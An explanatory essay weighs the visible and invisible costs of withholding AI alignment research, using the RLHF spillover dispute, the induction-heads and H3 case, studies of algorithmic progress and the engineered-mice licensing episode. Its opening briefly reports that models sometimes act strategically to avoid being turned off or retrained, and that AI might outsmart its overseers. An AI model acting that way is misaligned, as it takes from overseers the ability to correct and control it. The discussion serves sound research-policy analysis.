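# Visible and invisible costs of withholding AI alignment research

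## The choice to withhold alignment research and its two kinds of error

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and to detect when they do not. Some of this work can also help people build more powerful AI, so researchers and funders who worry about the dangers of AI sometimes choose not to do, fund or publish it. "Withholding" means any of these decisions, but only when the motive is concern about speeding up AI development.

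Withholding alignment research is a mistake if the research would have made AI safer, and releasing it is a mistake if it mostly helps others build stronger systems. The second mistake is easier to see, because outsiders can often trace a published result to a more powerful system that uses it, but they can't trace the effects of a useful result that never appeared. Some people in the field suspect that this difference makes researchers and funders too cautious about publishing. But researchers also have reasons to publish, such as credit and career advancement.

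### How safety work can make AI more powerful

*Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The basic worry was that an AI system might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users, and might be in a strong position to pursue them. Developers had not yet built models that reliably follow their safety specifications, and models sometimes acted strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained. The call covered 21 research areas. In some, one team tries to keep a model within set rules while another looks for inputs that make it break them. Others involve reading a model's internal activity for signs of harmful behavior, or building theories of why models generalize well in some cases and badly in others.

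Much of this work concerns systems that do not exist yet. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but expresses great worry about later ones. Open Philanthropy gave a reason for that kind of worry when it said that many current techniques work only as long as the AI cannot outsmart the people overseeing it.

Anyone who thinks this way has a reason to care about timelines (estimates of how long it will take to build AI of some stated high capability). *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that at each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure that the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity, even if AI does most of the alignment work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so extra staff cannot make up for lost years. A commenter on *A note about differential technological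 development* weighs interpretability (research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network) by how far it advances this sequential work and how much of the remaining time it uses up.

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, safely or not. When safety research advances capabilities, the advance is called a capabilities spillover, or in many sources a "capabilities externality". *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two ways this can happen. Safety research can make an AI better at doing what people want, which makes it a more useful tool even if its underlying skills stay the same. Some safety research may also have to improve the skills themselves. For instance, a system that learns human values from examples may need a very good model of human psychology.

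The same post raises a different danger, in deployment. A house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby is not profitable, so its maker has a strong reason to hold it back. Suppose safety research removes that fault, while the faults that could end in catastrophe appear only in much more capable systems. The research has then removed the failures that kept companies careful. Companies also bear only part of the loss if humanity goes extinct, so they will accept more risk than is good for everyone else. Research that brings the risk just under a company's own limit could lead to a release that is still far too dangerous for the world.

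Researchers disagree about how often safety work does any of this. One much-debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgments of its outputs.

### Not doing, not funding, not publishing

The researcher, or whoever sets the team's agenda, decides whether to do a piece of research. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, for example, have suggested that people interested in interpretability consider safer topics, or safer areas within interpretability, or proceed carefully if they are confident that the net effect is positive. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), a post by the pseudonymous user 307th on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, includes their advice among its examples. A researcher who follows such advice may drop an idea before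 anyone else hears of it.

Grantmakers' stated rules about what not to fund differ a good deal. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, says the fund tries to screen out grants with a high enough probability of serious harm. The fund worries in particular about work that may significantly speed up AI, because faster progress may leave less time to develop and apply protective measures. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had a narrower rule in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a now-archived $20 million program run with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on standard measures such as accuracy. This rules out ordinary performance work presented as safety research, but not necessarily a new way of looking inside models that turned out to be more useful for building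 them than for checking them.

A coalition of funders led by the UK AI Security Institute has a different emphasis. Its fund, *The Alignment Project*, launched in 2025 and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The fund's *Application Guidance* lists five criteria for first-stage applications: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether others can act on the results, and whether the team can deliver. None of them mentions spillovers, and applicants should explain how their findings will reach other people. Each funder in the coalition may also score full applications by its own criteria. In a UK government press release, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment urgent and under-resourced and said that progress was too slow. A funder who shares that view will worry mainly about research that never happens.

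One funder's refusal stops a project only if nobody else pays for it. EA Funds announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it was shutting its Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. With applicants' consent, the fund sent most of its applications to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders consider the same projects, which makes it harder for a single cautious funder to block one.

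Authors, and often their employers, decide whether to withhold research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results internal by default. Nate Soares of MIRI later encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work private insofar as it could significantly advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Researchers can also withhold a result partially, for example by showing it only to a few trusted groups.

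Some of these decisions are easier to undo than others. Researchers who withhold a result can still build on it and publish it next year, but they cannot take back a paper that thousands of people have read. Research that nobody did is harder to recover than a withheld result, because the time has been lost. *When is AI safety research harmful* draws on this to argue for continuing when in doubt, since stopping a research program is much easier than starting one. A commenter replied that stopping is often harder than starting, because a line of work can be very hard to end once people draw salaries for it, especially if outsiders cannot easily judge its value.

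### Two errors

To simplify, suppose each piece of research is either helpful or harmful on balance, counting both safety progress and spillovers. "Withheld" covers unpublished research as well as research that nobody did or funded.

| | Helpful on balance | Harmful on balance |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Right decision. Others can use and cite the work. | Error: releasing harmful work. There is a paper with authors and a date, and perhaps a later system that uses its method. |
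| Withheld | Error: withholding helpful work. Outsiders see nothing. | Right decision. Outsiders see nothing here either. |

When harmful alignment research is released, critics can name the paper and its funder and look for the method in later systems. The harm from withholding helpful research is harder to trace. Withholding leaves at most a private file or a rejected application, and if an accident happens later, nothing shows which missing study would have prevented it.

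Outsiders can't tell the two cells in the bottom row apart, so a team gets as little public credit for wisely withholding a dangerous result as it gets blame for withholding a useful one. The top row is also less transparent than it seems. Engineers can use an idea without citing it, and even when the link is clear, someone else might have published the same method a few months later, so estimating the size of the harm still means guessing what would have happened otherwise.

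The French economist Frédéric Bastiat gave the classic account of this kind of mistake in *What is Seen and What is Not Seen* (1850). A boy breaks a window and his father pays a glazier six francs to fix it. Onlookers see the glazier's income and conclude that accidents are good for trade. They do not see the shoes or the book that the father would have bought with the same money. Bastiat wrote that a good economist considers both the visible effects and those that must be foreseen.

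The parallel with research is useful but imperfect. Bastiat could be sure that something was lost, because the father would have had both a window and a pair of shoes if the window had not been broken, but a withheld alignment project might not have worked. It would also be a mistake to infer a large loss just because losses of this kind are invisible.

### A hypothesis from 2023

In a LessWrong post, 307th argues that people worried about AI risk have come to treat slowing AI down as an end in itself. The post criticizes "individual withdrawal", which means steps these people take on their own, such as leaving alignment research unpublished, as opposed to government rules or agreements among companies. 307th thinks nearly all individual withdrawal would fail an unbiased cost-benefit analysis.

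The post lists several costs to alignment research. Results do not reach the people building the most advanced systems, and alignment researchers drift apart from them. The quality of the research falls because researchers avoid certain topics and stop talking freely, even to one another. The post also argues that promising alignment work will tend to have implications for capabilities, because knowing how to build an aligned general intelligence involves knowing how to build a general intelligence. If that is right, a rule against work that could advance capabilities would exclude the best alignment projects first.

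A commenter rejected that last step, arguing that the best alignment work is theoretical and does not need large models, so the field would lose little by setting aside experimental work that promotes capabilities. The commenter also thought the balance of risks favored caution. If the cautious theorists are wrong and people follow them, experimental alignment work slows down, but capabilities slow down even more. If the theorists are right and people ignore them, capabilities speed up in exchange for alignment work that is less useful. Much therefore depends on whether good alignment research needs contact with powerful systems. 307th thinks it does, and that alignment will not be very hard, but does not claim great confidence in either belief.

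The post's larger omission is an estimate of how much time withholding research gains. A cost-benefit analysis needs one, but 307th leaves it to the reader. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who replied at length, agreed that most of the drawbacks were real but objected to the general verdict. He decides case by case, because some actions shorten timelines a great deal for almost no safety benefit and others do the reverse. He considers silence clearly better when an idea is one that people must discover on the way to general AI. Someone else will publish it sooner or later, so he can think about it privately until then and discuss it openly afterward. He admitted that he will never know whether he is making the right decisions.

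In a comment below the post, 307th suggests three psychological causes for the caution. The first is loss aversion, in which the fear of making AI risk worse is stronger than the pleasure of making it better. The second, which 307th calls status quo bias, is that people who do something about AI seem to take on responsibility for the problem, while those who hold back do not. Psychologists would probably call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by not acting. The third is that fear distorts estimates of probability. The benefits and harms of any single paper are indirect and equally uncertain, but a frightened person doubts the benefits and finds the harms plausible.

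307th offers no data for any of this, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. Byrnes added that some people follow a principle like "first, do no harm", a motive that does not fit the hypothesis well. Someone who withholds research for that reason may have estimated the consequences accurately but given them less weight in the decision.

### What would show that caution is excessive

Three things would have to be true. The forgone progress has to be real, meaning the research would have worked, people would have used it, and nobody else was about to produce it. That progress has to outweigh the spillovers that withholding avoided. And decision-makers have to systematically underweight it, beyond the mistakes anyone makes under uncertainty.

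To make the last condition more exact, let *p* be the probability that a result is helpful on balance, *B* the benefit of releasing it if it is helpful, and *H* the harm of releasing it if it is not. Releasing has the better expected outcome when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). This threshold is one half if the benefit and harm are equal, and three quarters if the harm is three times the benefit.

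In that second case, a careful researcher withholds results that have a 70% chance of being helpful. This policy is correct even though seven in ten of the withheld results will turn out to be helpful. So even a long list of good alignment ideas that were never published would not show that anyone was biased.

Bias would shift the threshold for releasing work. If the possible benefit and harm are equal, a funder who counts the unseen benefit at only half its true size would require a two-thirds probability that the work will help, instead of one half, and would reject any work that falls between the two. An author eager to publish might instead count the harm at half its true size, and would then release work with little more than a one-in-three chance of helping.

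## How capabilities spillovers are traced and sized

Critics usually estimate *H*, the harm from releasing the wrong result, by starting from a visible use of a safety team's published result, either in a later paper that cites it or in a product. They credit the result with part of the capability improvement in that paper or product, then estimate how much sooner the improvement arrived because of it.

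Each step can go wrong. Authors sometimes cite work that merely interested them. An improvement on a small model may disappear on a large one. A product combines many changes, so crediting one of them means guessing how the product would have done without it. Turning an improvement into days or weeks also means guessing when somebody else would have had the same idea and how much one improvement speeds up the whole field.

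The dispute over RLHF is one of the few about spillovers in which people estimated their size in days or weeks, and one of the method's developers took part in it.

### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and defended that work in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Before 2017, he wrote, many alignment researchers and most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He considered such training the simplest plausible approach to alignment, but expected it to run into trouble because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and because an AI might turn on its overseers too quickly for anyone to correct it. He wanted to build the simple version first so that researchers could observe these failures and work on fixes.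 Several of the proposed fixes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need much of the same machinery.

Training on human feedback has an unusually well-documented path from safety research to commercial use. Christiano first considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to start with real people. A 2017 prototype with language models did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. After a follow-up project, the method seemed ready for products, and some of the team went on to apply it to them.

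Christiano still thought the spillover was small. Safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and were not trying to speed it up. Companies could get most of the commercial benefit from imitation learning, which trains a model to copy examples of good answers. The more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone would develop it. He also expected part of any delay to reverse itself, because without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and then moved faster once they noticed their mistake.

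In a footnote he added long afterward, Christiano made what he called wild guesses about the effects of his RLHF and early language-model work from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that it put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He also guessed that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. These two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But they cover only his own contribution, and many other people contributed to RLHF.

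Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that the effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of added investment in capabilities research. He credited most of it to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. When Reuters reported an estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. But the number of users measures only the product's success, and the two men disagreed mainly about what had caused that success.

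### Whether supervised training would have done as well

Christiano saw other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users and made it easy to try, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good dialogues, a form of imitation learning, would have had a very similar effect. If he was right, RLHF accounts for little of ChatGPT's effect, however large that effect was.

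OpenAI's releases allowed a rough comparison between RLHF and supervised training. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One commenter had run small conversational tests on text-davinci-002 and later on ChatGPT, and found ChatGPT qualitatively better. Others pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed its data or other parts of the training between the two versions, so neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF.

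The definition of RLHF also poses a problem. The older model learned from human ratings too, and some people use "RLHF" broadly enough to include that. Under the broad definition, comparing OpenAI's two models shows the difference between two kinds of RLHF, but not how a company would have managed without it.

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. He called the chatbot economically unviable and took it as evidence that companies had no adequate substitute for RLHF. A critic replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, noting that it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Habryka found this plausible but doubted it, and suggested a bet.

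One commenter suggested that RLHF may produce good answers only about as often as supervised training does, but be better at preventing bad ones, which would fit both men's evidence. If so, ordinary benchmark scores would understate RLHF's commercial value, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about bad answers.

They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman had safety motives of his own. An RLHF team at another organization, with no ties to Christiano, would have been better evidence.

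Habryka also remembered earlier conversations in which people defended RLHF research by saying it might not happen without them. His complaint is fair, because if others were about to develop RLHF, the early work caused less of a spillover but also added less to safety. Christiano answered that doing it earlier let researchers start sooner on harder problems. He admitted that this had gone worse than he hoped, because most of the follow-up methods did not work well with GPT-3. He had expected some of them to work on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. He conceded that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches that worked on smaller models.

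### When separate attributions exceed the whole

Christiano had a more general objection to the $10 billion. Investment in AI also depended on the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the success of earlier models and many other factors. If each of these were credited as generously as ChatGPT was, he argued, the total would be many times larger than the variation in investment being explained.

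Suppose a company can't launch a chatbot without both a strong underlying model and a training method that makes it presentable. The people who built the model and the people who developed the training method can each truthfully say that the product would not exist without them. If each group is therefore credited with 100% of the product, the shares add up to 200%. A critic who adds up the spillovers from many alignment papers can double-count in this way, and so can a defender who adds up the papers' safety benefits.

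In reply, Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and that about half of this could vary from year to year. He attributed half of that variation to products, which left $50 billion to $125 billion. His $10 billion for ChatGPT was 8% to 20% of this amount, which he found believable for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano had not realized that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and was probably willing to agree that ChatGPT had raised the total by 2% to 5%. He also offered a statistical point in Habryka's favor. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects can add up to much more. For example, if investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². This makes a $10 billion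 effect more plausible than it first sounds, but does not show that ChatGPT had one.

The two then compared estimates of time.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | No figure |
| Speed-up from the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | Little | At least half |

Habryka's estimate was higher partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly toward general AI than most AI investment does. He guessed this made each dollar three to five times as harmful. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than the investment figures suggest.

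Habryka's figures imply that RLHF brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer through ChatGPT alone, while Christiano's imply something more like days. Both men reached their estimates by multiplying guesses. Even after they agreed on the $10 billion, their estimates were still several weeks apart because they disagreed about how to convert money into time.

### Reinforcement learning after 2023

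At the time of that exchange, developers used reinforcement learning on language models mainly as a finishing step, to make a capable model more helpful and presentable. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of the reward comes from answers a computer can check, such as solutions to math problems, so this training depends less on human judgment than RLHF does.

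In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to estimate how much more computing power OpenAI would have needed for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, to bring its ordinary GPT-4o model up to the level of its reasoning model o1. On three benchmarks of science and math questions, early reasoning models brought about the same improvement as a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training computing power. Ho and Berg attributed about half of the benefit to the reinforcement learning itself. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

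Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of capabilities rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models, all built on the same base model, entirely to reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training.

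Reinforcement learning has done much more for capabilities than anyone could have seen from ChatGPT, but it is unclear how much of this is a spillover from RLHF. Reinforcement learning is decades older than RLHF, and researchers had already used it to master games such as Go. RLHF teams may have contributed practical experience and software for applying it to large language models, and Christiano mentions that the early language-model work required significant infrastructure. The estimates of one to four weeks and eight to sixteen weeks do not count this contribution separately, and the Epoch AI figures do not separate the effect of RLHF from that of other work.

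The cost of the training is weak evidence about whether the discovery depended on the safety researchers' early work. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites Ege Erdil's estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning phase of its R1 model, while leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars on pre-training. Many organizations could have afforded that experiment, which makes it more likely that someone would have tried it without the earlier work. But DeepSeek released R1 after o1 had shown that the approach worked, so we cannot infer from R1's low cost how long the discovery would otherwise have taken.

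### Induction heads and H3

A smaller case, from interpretability, has a clearer trail of citations. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. They argued that this kind of operation accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt. That December, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) drew on the idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve a rival to the Transformer.

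A Transformer uses an operation called attention to compare each word with the words before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this computation. A state space model instead carries forward a running summary, and its computation grows almost in proportion to the length. But state space models were worse at language, and Fu and colleagues used two toy tasks to find out why. In one, a special marker appears twice in a string of letters, and the model must output the letter that followed it the first time. In the other, the model must recall which value went with which key. Attention solved both tasks perfectly. On the marker task, two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%, where guessing would score 5%.

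Fu and colleagues concluded that these models were bad at recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One component stores recent words, another keeps information over the whole text, and multiplication lets the layer compare them. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the toy tasks. Its perplexity on ordinary web text was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for the Transformer and 24.0 for the better of the two older state space models. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

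The interpretability work supplied a diagnosis and a way to test for it, but other parts of H3 came from elsewhere. Fu and colleagues took the multiplication from linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute, and cite separate work for the task with keys and values. FlashConv, their method for running the model faster, is hardware engineering.

In the paper's most striking result, a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the Transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. But when Fu and colleagues built the same hybrid with an older state space layer, it scored 19.8, so most of the lead over the Transformer didn't depend on H3. They did scale the H3 hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and it still had lower perplexity than Transformers of the same size.

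H3 did not last as a leading design. According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), it was the first state space model to close most of the gap with attention in language, but it processed every input by the same fixed rule. Later models, including Mamba, removed that limitation. Some commercial models mix state space layers with attention, as H3's hybrid did, including AI21 Labs' Jamba (2024), which uses Mamba layers. The survey also describes FlashConv as a direct ancestor of later software for running state space models efficiently. FlashConv is the part of the H3 paper that owes least to interpretability, so crediting induction heads with everything that followed from H3 would overstate the spillover.

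The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treats H3 as a real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical. Its author doubted that H3 or a successor, Hyena, which also credited interpretability research, would shorten timelines much, but the two cases led the author to take the risks of publishing more seriously. In reply, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that he knew of no real capabilities advance from work of this kind, and especially none that had persisted as models grew. He did not conclude that researchers should publish everything. Few of these ideas survive, so each case provides little evidence, and a single idea that did survive could have a very large effect.

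Another commenter objected that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment. The commenter thought general discoveries about how models work would be used more often for capabilities than for alignment, because more people work on capabilities and they are easier to improve. The commenter recommended studying narrower subjects, such as a model's values. A defender of broader research answered that it can reveal problems nobody knew to look for.

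Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives interpretability much more credit for capabilities. He writes that induction heads led to better state space models, naming H3 and a later design called BASED. He also credits sustained study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements", and writes that careful study of Transformers helped researchers find better ways to represent word order, which helped models handle very long texts.

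Potts counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, including analysis by people with no interest in alignment. Chan asked only about advances that grew out of interpretability research and survived at scale. Potts also had a different purpose from Chan. He was answering skeptics who think the field is useless, so improvements to models helped his case. A safety researcher suspected of speeding up AI has the opposite incentive. On safety, however, Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to.

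### Dividing up algorithmic progress

Following one paper at a time may give a poor sense of how large spillovers are overall. Another approach starts with the total improvement in AI training methods and divides it among its sources. If alignment research was an important cause, it should account for a noticeable share.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace gains in pre-training efficiency to specific improvements. An earlier study had estimated that better methods reduced the computation language models needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with individual improvements removed, and compared how much older and newer designs gain from more computation. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they could account for a factor of about 3,360.

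Two changes account for most of the progress. Switching from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352. The other change was in how developers divided computing power between a larger model and more training data. They had followed a rule from a 2020 OpenAI paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues until DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper showed in 2022 that they should use more data. This correction contributed a factor of 3.7. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer accounts for 72% of the progress and the two changes together for 88%.

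Alignment research can therefore have contributed little to pre-training efficiency. Google researchers developed the Transformer for translation, and the Chinchilla paper was about getting the most from a computing budget. The remaining 12% plainly did not all come from safety work, and even if it had, the share would be modest.

The study also measured an example of double counting. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the improvements they had tested and got a factor of 21.7, but the same improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, the separate estimates overstated the total by about half, even in controlled experiments on small models. Estimates of how separate papers affected a worldwide industry could easily be further off.

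The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline and on the scale of the model. Gundlach and colleagues found that one series of modern models would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with standard Transformers. Some innovations look minor in small models and become important only with much more computation, so an author who runs only small experiments before publishing may not find out that a result is dangerous.

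Data may matter more than any of these designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in the text that developers train them on. They found that data accounted for most of the progress, though they caution against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. It also warns that changing some assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

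These studies are better evidence about pre-training than about RLHF. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, along with other methods that make a model more useful without making pre-training more efficient. Alignment research has been most active on those methods, so it could account for a small share of pre-training progress and still have a large spillover later in training.

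### Safety-minded founders

Christiano thought critics of his record were wrong to focus on RLHF. In his view, the bigger argument that he and his colleagues had done harm was that people motivated by safety had helped train language models at all. Others extend this argument from individual careers to whole companies.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that ideas and communities concerned with alignment played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The writer suspects the effect on timelines was large and, with considerable uncertainty, would feel better about a world without the three companies. If that is right, counts of papers and citations leave out the largest spillover, as would a study of training efficiency. Kaplan and three of his coauthors on the 2020 OpenAI paper, including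 Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. In their analysis, Gundlach and colleagues treat the 2020 paper only as the source of a rule that others improved on, and do not include any encouragement it gave companies to spend more on larger models.

In one forum exchange, a participant defended safety research by arguing that it probably affects safety more than capabilities, because safety researchers are a small share of everyone working on capabilities but a large share of everyone working on safety. Another participant replied that this argument stopped being convincing once OpenAI and Anthropic existed, since the two companies were responsible for a huge part of the past decade's progress and had close ties to safety researchers. On this view, estimates of spillovers should count helping to create such companies as capabilities work.

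The defender accepted much of the history but doubted that it would repeat. When few people took general AI seriously, those who did were unusually likely to start or join a company trying to build it, and many of them had come to the subject through worries about safety. Now that the idea is common, the defender argued, persuading one more person to work on safety should speed up AI development much less. The critic replied that many researchers accept the idea of general AI only because it has become respectable, and that people who think for themselves about advanced AI still do more than others to work out what to build next.

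The claim about founders has the same problems as the claim about RLHF, on a larger scale. Its defenders need some idea of who would otherwise have built the leading companies, and how much later. OpenAI and Anthropic also employed many of the same people, so a critic who blames the safety community separately for each company may count part of the effect twice. Another commenter added that anyone who blames the community for these companies should also credit it with the broader benefits of its work, such as drawing public attention to the dangers of AI.

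Even a very large effect of this kind would be a poor argument for withholding a particular paper. To start a company, the founders needed money, staff and a belief that general AI was possible and important, not an unpublished interpretability result. Safety advocates had been spreading that belief in public for years.

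## What is lost when research is not done or not shared

Withheld alignment research leaves no citations or products from which to estimate *B*, the benefit of releasing a helpful result. But economists have measured similar losses in other sciences, where companies and governments restricted access to laboratory mice, gene sequences, inventions and foreign journals.

Secrecy keeps a result from other researchers, while abstention (nobody does or funds the work) means the result is never produced. But a team that drops a project usually does something else instead, so the loss is only the difference in value between the two projects. If a group gives up a risky interpretability project for a safer one that is nearly as useful, alignment research loses little. When a team keeps a result secret, no replacement project offsets the loss, because the team has already spent the time.

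### How withholding slows alignment research

The basic reason to publish alignment research is that the problem is probably hard enough that many people will have to combine partial solutions, which requires knowing about one another's work. Published results also reach people whom private drafts would miss, especially newcomers. Publishing builds the reputations of researchers and organizations, and it makes other scientists aware that the field exists. Authors also check their work more carefully when they expect others to read it, and readers catch the mistakes they miss.

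Suppose a team believes it has found the part of a language model that represents deception. If the team publishes, another group can test the finding on other models and may discover that this part also responds to fictional dialogue. Close colleagues probably share the team's assumptions, so if only they see the finding, everyone involved may miss the mistake and spend the next year building a lie detector based on it. Showing the draft to a few trusted outsiders would prevent some of this, though the team may choose people who already agree with it.

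Secrecy also hides failures. Four groups might each think of trying an approach that takes six months to fail. If the first doesn't publish its failure, the four could spend up to two years of work on it in total, instead of six months. Some repetition is useful, because a programming error may have caused the first failure, but a group can only decide whether an experiment is worth repeating if it knows that somebody has tried it. A policy of keeping results internal by default, like MIRI's, can keep dead ends secret too, even though few people would withhold one for fear of speeding up AI.

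Newcomers lose more than established researchers do when alignment research is withheld. Private drafts circulate among people who already know each other, so a student far from any alignment group can't learn from them which problems are open or which methods work. Without that knowledge, the student is less likely to produce work that would get them hired. Years later, the field has fewer researchers because some of these students went into other fields.

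Universities hire and promote people largely on their publications, so a researcher with three years of secret work may look to a hiring committee like someone who has done very little. The whole field has a similar problem. In *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, 307th argues that the credibility of AI risk is closely tied to how many leading AI researchers take it seriously, and notes that a well-known public statement on AI risk listed such researchers first among its signatories. 307th is mainly criticizing people who leave mainstream AI research, but the argument also applies, less strongly, to those who stay and stop publishing. Seeking this standing has a drawback, because if other AI researchers give the most credit to results that improve their own models, a field that wants their approval will tend to produce more of those results.

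A method for detecting deception protects nobody until a company uses it on a real system. The company's engineers have to hear about it, trust it and find it cheap enough to run. A team can describe a secret method privately to one company, but that company would then have to rely on something few outsiders have tested, and its competitors would go without. Many spillovers also happen through adoption. RLHF went from a safety team into commercial products, so a rule keeping companies from adopting it would have prevented both its benefits and its harms.

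Publishing most of a team's work may not limit the loss much. In his reply to 307th's post, Byrnes noted that the part researchers leave out may be essential for alignment.

### Engineered mice

Comparing open research directly with restricted research would be misleading because the two differ in quality. For example, companies have more reason to restrict valuable research. A fair test needs a case in which access changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

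In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice for medical research. The Cre-lox method lets scientists switch off a gene in one chosen tissue, and Onco mice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. Academics who wanted a license had to report their progress to DuPont every year, limit how they shared mice with colleagues, and give DuPont a share of the revenue from any resulting commercial product. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that replaced these terms with a simple, free license for academic research.

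*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared Cre-lox and Onco mice with types whose availability did not change, mainly knock-out mice, which lack a chosen gene. The University of Utah held a patent on the knock-out method but never enforced it. Scientists who use an engineered mouse usually cite the paper that first described it, so citations give a rough measure of how much research uses each mouse. Before the agreements, papers on the restricted mice and on knock-out mice gained citations at statistically indistinguishable rates. The sample contained 2,171 mice, but only 130 were Cre-lox or Onco mice.

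Murray and colleagues allowed two years for the agreements to affect what scientists published. After that, annual citations to the newly accessible mice were 30% higher than expected from the comparison group. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% later, so it was more than a brief rush of delayed projects. Citations rose by 38% among senior scientists who had never cited a given mouse before, and by a statistically insignificant 13% among those who had.

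DuPont's restrictions on the mice mainly kept out people who were not yet using them. Asking existing users how much the restrictions held back research would have missed most of the loss. An alignment group could make the same mistake if it asks only its own circle how much secrecy holds back research.

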